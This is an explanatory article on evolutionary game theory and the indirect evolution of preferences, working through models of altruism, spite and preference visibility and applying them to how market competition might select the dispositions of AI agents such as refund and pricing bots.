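# Indirect evolution of preferences and the market selection of AI agent dispositions

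## Payoffs, preferences and selection

The indirect evolution of preferences is a branch of evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviors spread or die out according to what they earn. Agents in its models act on their own preferences, which may include fairness, loyalty or spite, but selection depends only on results (offspring in biology, money and customers in a market). Economists developed the approach to explain why people care about anything besides their own gain. The same models are relevant to companies that use AI agents, since a company can give an agent many different tendencies and its earnings then depend on them.

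Suppose two online retailers each use an AI agent to handle refund requests. The first retailer's agent pays on the customer's word, while the second's requires a photograph, a receipt and the returned parcel before paying. Similar products are already on the market. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced agents that handle refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

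Fraud figures alone are not enough to predict whether competition would favor the trusting agent or the demanding one, because what each earns depends on how other people respond to it. Return fraud and abuse cost retailers billions of dollars a year, and WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026) describes retailers using AI and robots to fight them. These losses are a reason to choose the demanding agent, but it can also drive away honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each retailer receives 100 claims a month for $40 each, and ten of them are false. The trusting agent loses $400 to the false claims. The demanding agent stops all ten, but each honest customer it drives away would have brought in $50 of later profit, so it does worse than the trusting agent if it loses more than eight of the ninety honest claimants. Now suppose word spreads that the first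 retailer pays without asking, and its false claims rise to thirty. Its loss is now $1,200, and the demanding agent could drive away 23 customers and still do better.

### The terms

The deployer is the company or person that puts an AI agent to work and bears its gains and losses. The counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the interaction. The material payoff is what a party actually earns from an interaction (money, customers, survival). Selection acts on this payoff, which biologists call fitness. A subjective preference is what an agent acts to bring about, which may differ from its material payoff. An AI agent's disposition is its stable tendency to act in a certain way towards others. The models treat a disposition as a subjective preference based only on the pattern in the agent's choices, whether or not the agent feels or wants anything.

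A generous agent gives the counterparty more than its deployer's immediate interest requires. A guarded agent protects its deployer against loss but gives up some mutual gain. Exploitation means benefiting from another's cooperation without cooperating in return. For example, a shopper exploits a seller by wearing a coat for a weekend and then claiming it arrived torn.

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) writes a player's objective as U = Π + B, where U is what the player tries to maximise, Π is its actual payoff, and B is its disposition, the difference between the two. A number τ sets the disposition's strength. When τ = 0, B is zero and the player maximises its own payoff. If B is τ times the other player's payoff, a positive τ describes an altruist and a negative τ a spiteful player.

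The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game for studying exploitation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Defect** | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the refund case, the retailer cooperates by paying promptly, and the customer cooperates by claiming only for real faults. The game fits this case only roughly, because a retailer and a shopper have different options and different amounts at stake, but both face a similar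 temptation to defect.

### Three steps

The indirect evolutionary approach has three steps: preferences produce behaviour, behaviour produces material payoffs, and payoffs change the mix of preferences in the population.

For example, an altruist with τ = 1 counts the other side's payoff as fully as its own. In the first step, it uses the sum of the two payoffs to choose an action. Against a cooperator, it values cooperation at 3 + 3 = 6 and defection at 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, it values cooperation at 0 + 5 = 5 and defection at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore always cooperates. In the second step, it collects its own material payoff, which is 3 from a cooperator and 0 from a defector. The sums from the first step affect only its choice of action.

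For the third step the models need a rule that turns payoffs into growth. The usual one is the replicator dynamics, equations in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Let x be the share of altruists, let everyone else be self-interested, and let pairs form at random. Altruists earn 3x on average. Self-interested players earn 5x + (1 − x), which is 1 + 4x. The altruists are behind by 1 + x whatever their share, and the equation becomes

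dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x),

which is negative for every mixed population. With the population split evenly, altruists average 1.5 and self-interested players 3. The altruists dwindle towards nothing.

Growth in these equations can mean something other than birth. Heifetz and colleagues study a broader family of dynamics, in which more successful types gain at the expense of less successful ones, and interpret it in several ways. Children may inherit their parents' preferences through genes or education. People may imitate the decision rules of those who do well. The number of individuals may also stay the same while successful ones take part in a larger share of all dealings. Imitation and growing influence are the natural interpretations for AI agents, because rivals copy a design that makes money and a retailer that prospers handles more of the market's refunds.

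A population is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer type can enter it and earn more than the residents. A self-interested population is stable against altruists, because a lone altruist meets almost only defectors and earns about 0 while the residents earn about 1. A population of altruists is not stable, because a lone defector earns 5 to their 3. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea for strategies in 1973. Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, extends it to preferences and makes it stricter. The residents must earn strictly more than the newcomers in every equilibrium the two types could reach. An equilibrium is a state in which no player could do better, by its own preferences, by changing only its own choice. Under this definition, a tie is enough to rule out stability. In a game where two players earn 2 each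 if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and nothing if they differ, a newcomer who always picks A earns the same as self-interested residents who also pick A. Self-interest is therefore neither stable nor unstable in this game.

### Fixed strategies and fixed preferences

The argument so far would be the same if the altruist were a device wired to cooperate. Ordinary evolutionary game theory treats all players this way. Each type has a fixed strategy, and selection acts directly on the strategies. Under random matching, a strategy can be stable only if it is a best reply to itself in material payoffs. Alger and Weibull conclude that a population playing a stable strategy behaves just like a population of self-interested maximisers, so motives add nothing to the explanation of its behaviour.

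Preferences matter once an agent can adjust its behavior to its opponent. Suppose an agent values mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3 and values every other outcome at its actual payoff. It cooperates when it expects cooperation, since 6 beats 5, and defects when it expects defection, since 1 beats 0. If players can tell which kind they are facing, two of these conditional cooperators can earn 3 from each other and still hold a self-interested opponent to 1. Alger and Weibull use a similar example, with slightly different numbers, to show how newcomers can get into a self-interested population. The conditional cooperator does this by pursuing what it values. Programmed players can do it too, but someone has to build into their strategy a "secret handshake" that makes them cooperate only with their own kind.

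The distinction between strategies and preferences also applies to software. A refund bot that pays every claim under $30 is a strategy in the ordinary theory's sense. An agent that is told to treat customers fairly and must work out what that requires in each case is closer to a preference.

### Two time scales

The scheme also has to assume that behaviour settles quickly given people's preferences, while preferences change slowly in response to the payoffs from that settled behaviour. Otherwise, selection would act on payoffs earned before behaviour had settled.

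*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models players who meet repeatedly and adjust their strategies using a rule that itself evolves. A selfish learner adopts a small change of strategy only if the change raises its own payoff. A learner using the rival rule tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn about the same, and to narrow the gap when they do not. In one simulated game, each player could pay 1 to give the other 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of them used the rival rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. That player began by cooperating occasionally, at a loss, and then moved to a conditional strategy under which its selfish opponent also earned more by cooperating.

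McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won when rules changed about as fast as strategies, but it was no longer stable in many of the classic games when rules changed more slowly. This is probably because a less selfish learner loses at first and gains only after its opponent has adapted. A retailer that scraps a generous refund agent after one bad month may therefore have measured only the early loss.

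### Markets as selectors

The idea that markets select among firms predates these models. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a firm cannot use "maximise profit" as a guide to action under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible outcomes. Firms that realise profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced those results. Alchian gives the example of thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where the traffic will be. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing course.

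A retailer's reason for choosing a generous design for its refund agent (kindness, carelessness, a vendor's default setting) therefore does not affect whether the design survives. Alchian also stressed that the standard is relative. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf, and a mediocre agent can likewise take over a market in which the other agents are worse.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that natural selection among businesses is a reason to accept the hypothesis that firms maximise profits, because the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival. Later work narrowed this claim. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter found that profit-maximisers come to dominate when prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, because their retained earnings grow fastest. However, Prajit Dutta and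 Roy Radner showed that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Blume and Easley had earlier shown that when prices shift as firms grow, the ranking of firms by profit also shifts, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Refund agents may well face the same complication if the profit a retailer earns from generosity depends on how many of its rivals are generous.

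The arguments so far concern whether profit-maximisers survive when others ignore their motives. Another approach began with Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a party to a conflict can gain from being visibly committed to a course of action, because the other side then changes what it does. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied this idea to emotions. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a person known to blush has an advantage when a deal requires trust. In Frank's model, tastes survive because they commit people to actions that will later look unattractive.

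Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalized the approach in 1992. They asked which preferences would be evolutionarily stable, rather than taking preferences as given. In their simple two-player game, where players knew each other's preferences, a preference for reciprocity was stable. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) found that types with an incentive to return harm for harm did better, even though retaliation could no longer undo the damage. A refund agent that spends $30 contesting a false $20 claim has this kind of disposition. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named the approach in 1998 and found that trustworthiness can be stable if others can observe it.

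Heifetz and colleagues turned these examples into a general challenge to Alchian and Friedman. They proved that in almost every game, some degree of almost any disposition raises a player's actual payoff through its effect on opponents who can see it. Selection therefore does not lead the population to pure payoff maximisation. The result covers spite and overconfidence as well as altruism, so it is not an argument for generosity in particular.

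Alger and Weibull's survey, which brings the two traditions together, concludes that selection favours material self-interest only when preferences are private, the population is large, and matching is random. Under those conditions, an unusual preference cannot influence opponents, who do not know of it, and its holders almost never meet, so they cannot benefit one another. The preference's success then depends on how well its holder's own action does against the resident type, and no action does better than the one with the highest payoff. An agent that is self-interested in this sense need not be guarded. If it pursued only its deployer's profit, it would pay refunds freely whenever doing so brought enough customers back.

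Each of the three conditions can fail in a market for AI agents. Customers may be able to tell a generous refund agent from a guarded one before they file a claim. Honest shoppers may drift towards one retailer and fraudsters towards another. A few large firms may handle most of the trade.

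## How caring about the other side can raise one's own payoff

Suppose that everyone who deals with an AI agent can tell what it cares about before they act. Its preference then affects its earnings in two ways. First, the agent will sometimes pass up the action that would earn it the most if the other side's behaviour were fixed. Second, the other side will behave differently because it knows what the agent cares about. This second effect, called the commitment effect, may gain the agent more than it loses by passing up that action.

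A self-interested agent cannot get the same benefit by announcing that it will be generous, because the other side knows it will drop its generosity as soon as doing so raises its own payoff. A real preference for generosity changes what the agent will do, which gives the other side a reason to respond.

### A model of two agents and their effort

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, built a model of this effect that is simple enough to solve by hand. Two agents each choose a level of effort, y. Agent i's material payoff is

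π_i = y_i(1 + m·y_j − y_i).

Each unit of effort earns 1 plus an amount that depends on the other side's effort, and the cost of effort grows with the square of the effort. The number m measures how much one side's effort raises the return on the other's. For example, a manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent might both forecast demand for the same product and share their data. If m is positive, good data from one makes the other's forecasting more productive.

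Each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's, so α does the same job as τ in the previous section. Each agent also knows the other's α. Agent i's best effort is the one at which a little more would no longer help by its own standard:

1 + m·y_j − 2y_i + α_i·m·y_j = 0, so y_i = [1 + m(1 + α_i)·y_j]/2.

An agent raises its effort by m(1 + α_i)/2 for each extra unit of effort it expects from the other side. When m is positive, a more caring agent works harder and responds more strongly to the other side's expected effort.

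Now suppose everyone in a large population has the same α, and a rare newcomer arrives with a different one. The newcomer meets almost nobody but residents, and a resident who sees the newcomer's preference adjusts to the effort it will produce. One more unit of effort therefore changes the newcomer's material payoff by

1 + m·y_j − 2y_i + m·y_i·[m(1 + α)/2].

The last term is the commitment effect. The resident responds with m(1 + α)/2 more effort, and each unit of that is worth m·y_i to the newcomer. The newcomer's own rule for choosing effort has α_i·m·y_j in the same place. No newcomer can improve on the residents' α if these two terms are equal when both sides have that α. Their efforts are then equal too and cancel out, leaving

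α = m(1 + α)/2, which gives α = m/(2 − m).

The stable degree of concern therefore equals the other side's rate of response. If the other side adds a third of a unit of effort for each unit an agent adds, the agent earns the most by giving the other side's payoff a third of the weight it gives its own.

There is a maximum when m lies between −2 and 1. Alger and Weibull recount that Bester and Güth considered only values between −1 and 1, and that Possajennikov proved the result for the wider range in 2000. A stable value also exists for m above 2, but this case has little practical meaning because two self-interested agents would keep raising each other's effort without limit.

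With m = 0.5, the stable α is 1/3. The table shows what different pairs do and earn.

| Pair (m = 0.5) | Efforts | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 0.667 each | 0.444 each |
| Two agents with α = 1/3 | 0.750 each | 0.469 each |
| α = 1/3 with a self-interested partner, concern visible | 0.727 and 0.682 | 0.446 and 0.465 |
| α = 1/3 with a self-interested partner, concern hidden | 0.722 and 0.667 | 0.441 and 0.463 |

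A caring agent whose concern is hidden puts in more effort than is good for it, while its partner carries on as usual. This costs it 0.003 compared with the 0.444 that self-interested agents earn from each other. If the partner can see the concern, it raises its own effort from 0.667 to 0.682, which is worth about 0.005 to the caring agent. The caring agent then earns 0.446 and can enter a self-interested population, but only because its concern is visible. (A later section takes up partners who see it only some of the time.)

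Caring can raise an agent's payoff even if it never meets another caring agent. Alger and Weibull stress that a rare altruist under random matching has almost no chance of meeting another altruist. It gains because self-interested agents treat it differently than they treat each other.

### Earning less than one's partner

The self-interested partner in the third row earns more than the caring agent, 0.465 against 0.446. *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, 鵜野's detailed review of the model in Japanese, gives a proof that the more altruistic side of a pair earns less than its partner whenever m is not zero. People often conclude from this that altruism must die out.

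However, selection compares each type's average payoff across the population, and self-interested residents rarely meet the caring newcomer. Nearly all of them earn 0.444 from each other, while the newcomer earns 0.446. For the same reason, a lone self-interested agent cannot spread among caring residents with α = 1/3. It earns 0.465, more than any partner it meets, but the residents earn 0.469 from each other. A company that judged its AI agent by whether it earned more than each counterparty could therefore replace it with one that earns less.

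More concern for the other side does not always raise an agent's own payoff. Two agents with α = 1 would earn 0.500 each, the most any pair can earn if they share equally. But a self-interested newcomer among such agents would earn 0.510, so that population is not stable. Agents in the stable population earn 0.469 each, so they get a little under half of the possible improvement over self-interest.

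The best degree of concern also depends on how much concern everyone else has. Against self-interested residents, an agent does best with an α of about 0.26. If the whole population had that value, its members would respond more strongly to effort, and the best α would rise to about 0.32. If the population then adopted each new best value in turn, the best α would rise to 0.33 and continue towards 1/3.

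### When selection favours spite

If m = −0.5, each side's effort reduces the return on the other's, and the formula gives α = −0.2, which is mild spite.

Bester and Güth concluded that self-interest is stable when m is negative, but they limited α to values from 0 to 1, which excludes spite. Bolle (2000) pointed out, in a comment on their paper also titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, that selection favors spite over self-interest in this case if spite is possible. Possajennikov made the same point.

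Two self-interested agents now each put in an effort of 0.400 and earn 0.1600. If one agent is visibly spiteful, it raises its effort to 0.421. Its self-interested partner then finds effort less worthwhile and cuts back to 0.395. The spiteful agent earns 0.1607, a tiny advantage but enough for spite to spread. If its spite were hidden, it would earn only 0.1596.

Once selection has brought every agent to α = −0.2, each puts in 0.417 and earns 0.1563, less than when all were self-interested. No agent can do better by changing alone. One that returned to self-interest, for example, would earn only 0.1558.

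Two players' actions are strategic complements when more of one makes the other more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes when more of one makes the other less worthwhile. Alger and Weibull report that selection favours altruism with complements and spite with substitutes in a much wider class of games than this one, provided that players can see each other's preferences.

Whether the two sides' efforts are complements or substitutes is a separate question from whether one side's effort helps or harms the other. A single number determines both in Bester and Güth's formula, but in other settings one side's effort can help the other and still be a substitute for the other's effort. Suppose two companies' agents both check a shared database for errors. Every check helps both companies, but the more one agent checks, the less there is for the other to find, so their efforts are substitutes.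 An agent that visibly does not care about the other company can leave more of the work to its partner, while one that visibly cares will end up doing most of it. Selection therefore works against concern for the other company in this case.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give a general rule that explains why. A disposition pays if the product of three signs is positive:

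- whether the other side's action helps (+) or harms (−) the agent;
- whether the actions are complements (+) or substitutes (−);
- whether the disposition makes the agent do more (+) or less (−).

An altruist does more of an action that helps the other side and less of one that harms it. In a symmetric game, each side's action affects the other's payoff in the same direction, so the signs of these two effects cancel out. Whether altruism raises one's own payoff then depends only on whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

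Heifetz and colleagues also proved that a population reaches m/(2 − m) if it starts with every α from −1 to 1 and better-earning types grow at the expense of worse-earning ones. Stability alone does not guarantee this. The proof covers nonzero values of m between −0.4 and 0.5, so both examples here fall just outside its range.

### Which dealings between AI agents fit each case

Joint work is the clearest case of complements, at least when each side's contribution is of little use alone. One company's agent may write software that another company's agent has to connect to its own systems, and careful work by either is wasted if the other is careless. Sharing information is similar when the two sides hold different pieces of it, as the manufacturer and the retailer do with their forecasts. Alger and Weibull give the example of hunting big game, which takes teamwork.

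By contrast, when people gather scarce food, they have to walk further if others have already gathered nearby. AI agents that compete for a fixed quantity are in a similar position. If two purchasing agents are searching for the same 500 concert tickets, each ticket one finds makes further searching less worthwhile for the other. A visibly relentless agent may therefore lead its rival to look elsewhere.

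鵜野 shows that Bester and Güth's payoff formula also describes the profits of two competing firms with no production costs. In this case, m is negative if the firms choose quantities and positive if they choose prices, because a higher price at one firm sends customers to the other and lets it charge more.

Altruism in this model is concern for the other player in the game, and it may be bad for everyone else, including the customers of AI agents that set prices. With m = 0.5, y is now the price, and it rises from 0.667 to 0.750 as selection moves the two agents from self-interest to α = 1/3, so customers pay about 12% more. When firms choose quantities and m = −0.5, mild spite lowers the price from 0.400 to 0.375.

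A preference can work like spite without looking spiteful. Fershtman and Judd showed this in 1987 with a model of two firms whose owners decide how to reward their managers. For example, suppose the market price is $100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs $40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 20 units and earns $400. If one owner instead rewards the manager 70% on profit and 30% on sales revenue, and the rival knows this, that manager produces 28 units and the rival cuts back to 16. The first firm then earns $448 and the rival $256. But if both owners do this, each firm produces 24 units and earns only $288. An AI sales agent with a visible taste for market share could likewise lead its competitors to cut back.

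### Were the preferences hand-picked?

Critics often object that the early work allowed only a few kinds of preference, chosen to suit the game. Bester and Güth's result for negative m partly supports this objection, since self-interest looked stable only because they had left out spite.

In the same game, Heifetz and colleagues replaced concern for the other side with overconfidence, so that agents care only about their own payoff but overestimate the return on their own effort. Selection then favours an overestimate of about 9% when m = 0.5 and about 5% when m = −0.5. An overconfident agent works harder than an accurate one, and its partner's response benefits it in both cases. So even where altruism succeeds, other preferences might have succeeded too.

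The best reply to the criticism is the general theorem of Heifetz and colleagues from the previous section. It covers almost any disposition in almost every game of a very broad class, so the commitment effect does not depend on a carefully chosen example. A self-interested agent is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a very small change in its behaviour barely lowers its payoff. The other side's response to that change usually has a larger effect. In the game with m = 0.5, an agent with α = 0.01 gains about fifty times as much from its partner's response as it loses through its own distorted choice, but at α = 1/3 the ratio is only about 1.6.

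The same argument applies to people who act through others. Heifetz and colleagues note that a player in almost any such game can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. An AI agent is a delegate of its deployer, although companies may not choose its preferences with this in mind.

The theorem relies on actions that can change by small amounts, as effort and prices can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with α below 1/4 always defects, as a self-interested agent would, so its slight concern for the other side gains it nothing. An agent with α between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates with a defector and defects on a cooperator, so it earns 0 against a self-interested opponent.

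Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied games of this kind in 2007 and removed almost all restrictions on preferences. Their players choose from a finite list of actions and can rank the possible outcomes in any order. According to Alger and Weibull's summary, when preferences are visible, a strategy can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn the players more if they both used it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation can be stable, but mutual defection cannot, because conditional cooperators like those in the previous section can enter a population of defectors.

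This is encouraging for cooperation, but it depends on the right preferences being available. Banerjee and Weibull (1995) allowed only three types of player: one that always insists, one that always yields, and one that is self-interested. They play a game in which two sides want the same thing and each can insist or yield. In Alger and Weibull's version, two players who insist lose 1 each, and two who yield get 2 each. If only one insists, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Self-interested players insist two-thirds of the time against each other and average 0.67. But they yield to a player who visibly always insists, so the first such player earns about 4. The type spreads until it makes up ten-thirteenths of the population, and the rest are self-interested. At that point, both types average only 0.15.

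## What selection favours when preferences are visible, hidden or faked

In the effort game, a caring agent did better than self-interested residents when its partner could see that it cared, and worse when its partner could not. In practice, a counterparty may know an agent's preferences in one deal but not in the next. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya's 2007 model covers the range from always visible to never visible with p, the probability that a player sees the other side's preferences before acting.

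### A model that allows every preference

Players from a large population meet in random pairs to play a game with a finite set of actions. Each player has a utility function that assigns a value to every combination of its own action and the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this function consists of four numbers. The model allows any values, so a player may like cooperating, want to do the opposite of whatever the other player does, or not care what happens.

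When two players meet, each independently sees the other's utility function with probability p. A player who doesn't see it knows only how common each type is. Both then play an equilibrium given what each knows.

The stability test introduces a small group of newcomers, who may have any preferences. Residents go on treating each other much as before, and everyone settles into an equilibrium with the newcomers. The population is unstable if the newcomers earn more than the residents in at least one such equilibrium. A tie does not make it unstable, though it would under Alger and Weibull's stricter definition.

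The results use two standards, efficiency and Nash equilibrium. Efficiency, as in the previous section, means that no other shared strategy would earn the players more. In a Nash equilibrium of the material game, no player could raise its own material payoff by changing only its own action. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would lower that payoff.

| Visibility | A stable outcome must be | In the Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) |
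|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | efficient | mutual cooperation |
| p close to 1 | efficient | mutual cooperation is the only candidate |
| p close to 0 | a Nash equilibrium, but inefficient ones may fail | neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection |
| p = 0 | a Nash equilibrium, and every strict one is stable | mutual defection |

The two middle rows cover only outcomes in which nobody randomises between actions.

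### The secret handshake

The argument behind the first row predates the model. Arthur Robson introduced it to biologists in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), where a mutant carries a signal that does not lower its fitness and looks for the same signal in others. The mutant plays the better equilibrium with those who have the signal, and treats those without it as they treat each other.

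When preferences are visible, the preference itself can serve as the signal. This is how the conditional cooperators described earlier, who value mutual cooperation at 6, enter a population of defectors. They never earn less than the residents. They average 1.02 to the residents' 1 when they make up 1% of the population, and 2 when they make up half of it.

Newcomers can enter any inefficient population in the same way. They need only share the residents' preferences, except that they also value some better outcome enough to settle on it when they meet each other.

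This is consistent with the effort game with m = 0.5, where agents with α = 1/3 earned 0.469 each and kept every newcomer out, even though 0.500 each was possible. They could do so because Bester and Güth's newcomers could differ from the residents only in how much they cared about the other side. A newcomer that acted like a resident among residents, but put in an effort of 1 with its own kind, would earn 0.469 from residents and 0.500 from another newcomer, so it would spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the same point about another model with a restricted set of preferences. Whether selection stops short of efficiency therefore depends partly on which preferences can arise, and for AI agents that depends on what developers can build and think of trying.

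It is harder to keep newcomers out of a cooperating population than to get them into a defecting one. Suppose all residents value mutual cooperation at 6, and a newcomer that does not care about the outcome defects a fifth of the time. A resident who knows this still prefers to cooperate, because it values cooperating at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and defecting at only 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The newcomer then averages 3.4, more than the 3 that residents earn from each other. Under full visibility, the cooperators who last are those who do not tolerate even occasional defection. Residents who value mutual cooperation at exactly 5, for example, are willing to cooperate only when certain that the other side will, so a newcomer that sometimes defects meets defection and earns at most 1.

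### When nobody can see

When p = 0, the handshake fails because newcomers cannot recognise each other, so they can cooperate with each other only by cooperating with everyone. When such newcomers make up 1% of the population, their average payoff is 0.03, while the defectors' is 1.04.

Samuelson (2004) also points out in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* that opponents cannot react to preferences they cannot see, so those preferences affect the holder's payoff only through the holder's own action. A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In any other outcome, some resident could earn more by acting differently, and a newcomer who prefers that better action can enter undetected.

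This restricts behaviour more than motives, since an agent that enjoys defecting earns the same as one that defects for the money. The outcome can also be a poor one. In the earlier game with actions A and B, a population that always plays B is stable when preferences are hidden, although everyone would earn 2 instead of 1 if all switched to A.

Ok and Vega-Redondo's *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001) studies populations in which members interact in subgroups and types that earn more become more common. The working-paper version shows that when types are hidden, preferences for one's own material payoff alone are globally stable in a large set of environments. When types are visible, preferences that also depend on how others fare can destabilise self-interest, and can do so globally if the subgroups are large enough.

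### Occasional glimpses

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a tiny chance that a player's preferences are seen makes a great deal of difference, at least in theory.

Let p = 0.1, and let newcomers who value mutual cooperation at 15 enter a population of defectors. A newcomer who recognises another knows that the other recognises it in return only a tenth of the time, and defects otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 to it, and defecting 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it cooperates. With anyone it does not recognise, it defects. When two newcomers meet, the possibilities are:

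- both recognise each other (1% of meetings) and earn 3 each;
- only one recognises the other (18%), so that one earns 0 and the other 5, an average of 2.5;
- neither recognises the other (81%), and both earn 1.

The average is 1.29, against the 1 that a resident earns. For general p it is 1 + 3p − p², which is above 1 whenever p is above zero. The newcomers also lose nothing to the residents, so mutual defection is not stable for any such p.

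Mutual cooperation does no better when p is small. A defector who enters a population of cooperators earns 5 from those who do not see what it is, and at least 1 from those who do, which comes to 5 − 4p. That exceeds 3 whenever p is below one half. For any p between 0 and 1/2, therefore, neither all-out cooperation nor all-out defection is stable in this game. (Above one half, cooperators can at least keep out plain defectors, though a subtler newcomer may still get in.)

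How fragile defection is depends on the payoffs. A newcomer who cooperates alone loses 1, but its partner gains 4, so even a one-sided handshake raises the newcomers' average payoff. In the game with actions A and B, a one-sided switch to A gives both players zero, so the handshake gives newcomers an advantage over a population playing B only if p is above two-thirds.

It also matters that when players observe each other's preferences, however rarely, they observe them accurately. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) instead gives players a signal that can be wrong. When the signal carries almost no information about the other player's preferences, all strict Nash equilibria are stable again, no matter how often the signal arrives.

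Recognition errors can make the handshake fail when newcomers are rare. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of a population of defectors and always recognise each other, but also mistake 5% of the defectors for their own kind. In 1,000 meetings, a newcomer meets about ten fellow newcomers and gains 2 more from each than it would from mutual defection. It also cooperates with about fifty defectors and loses 1 each time. Its average payoff per meeting is 0.97, compared with about 1.00 for the defectors. The newcomers would do better than the defectors only if they started at more than about 2.7% of the population. A generous AI agent looking for generous partners has the same difficulty while such partners are rare, because even a fairly good test will mostly select agents that aren't generous.

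### Partial visibility in the effort game

Effort can change by small amounts, so visibility has a more gradual effect there. The following calculation extends Bester and Güth's model to partners who see an agent's concern only with probability p.

As before, everyone in the population has the same α, and a rare newcomer has α_i. A resident who sees the newcomer's α_i adjusts its effort to what the newcomer will do. A resident who does not see it assumes that it is dealing with another resident and puts in the usual effort. The newcomer does not know which of these it is facing, so it chooses its effort y_i in response to the average effort it expects, ȳ:

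1 + m(1 + α_i)·ȳ − 2y_i = 0.

One more unit of effort from the newcomer raises a seeing resident's effort by m(1 + α)/2 and leaves an unseeing resident's effort unchanged. On average the response is p·m(1 + α)/2. The effect of that unit on the newcomer's expected material payoff is therefore

1 + m·ȳ − 2y_i + m·y_i·[p·m(1 + α)/2].

No newcomer can do better than the residents if both expressions are zero at the residents' own α. All efforts are then equal, and what remains is

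α = pm(1 + α)/2, which gives α = pm/(2 − pm).

With p = 1 this is the earlier formula, m/(2 − m), and with p = 0 it gives pure self-interest.

| Visibility (m = 0.5) | Stable α | Effort | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.33 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.700 | 0.455 |
| p = 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |

We can check the middle row by introducing newcomers into a population with α = 1/7, where residents earn 0.4550 from each other. A self-interested newcomer earns 0.4544, because half of its partners see that it is self-interested and hold back a little. A newcomer with α = 1/3 earns 0.4539, because too few partners see its concern to make up for its extra effort. If agents could tell whether a partner had seen their preferences, the stable α would be slightly higher, at about 0.15.

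Halving the visibility cuts the stable level of concern by more than half, because residents who care less also respond less to the effort they see. Spite also weakens as visibility falls. With m = −0.5, the stable α goes from −0.20 at full visibility to −0.11 at p = 0.5.

The visibility an agent needs depends on how far its preferences are from self-interest. Among self-interested residents with m = 0.5, a very slight concern for the other side is an advantage at any p above zero, while an agent with α = 1/3 does better than the residents only if its partners see its concern at least 65% of the time. Heifetz and colleagues also adapted their general method to imperfectly observed preferences. For a company, a strongly generous AI agent is a poor choice unless most counterparties recognise its generosity, whereas a mildly generous one carries very little risk.

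### Paying to find out

So far p has been a fixed number, but counterparties can often choose to spend resources investigating whom they are dealing with. Güth and Kliemt studied this problem with a game of trust, which they also used in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (1998).

Suppose a buyer's agent must decide whether to pay a seller in advance. If it does not, they make a smaller deal worth 4 to each. If it pays and the seller delivers, they get 8 each. If it pays and the seller does not deliver, the seller gets 10 and the buyer gets 0. Only some sellers care enough about keeping their word to deliver.

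A buyer that knows nothing about the seller should trust if more than half of sellers are trustworthy. If the buyer can find out for certain at a cost of 0.8, checking is worthwhile only when between 20% and 80% of sellers are trustworthy. Below 20%, the buyer will nearly always learn that it should make the smaller deal, and above 80%, nearly every seller delivers anyway.

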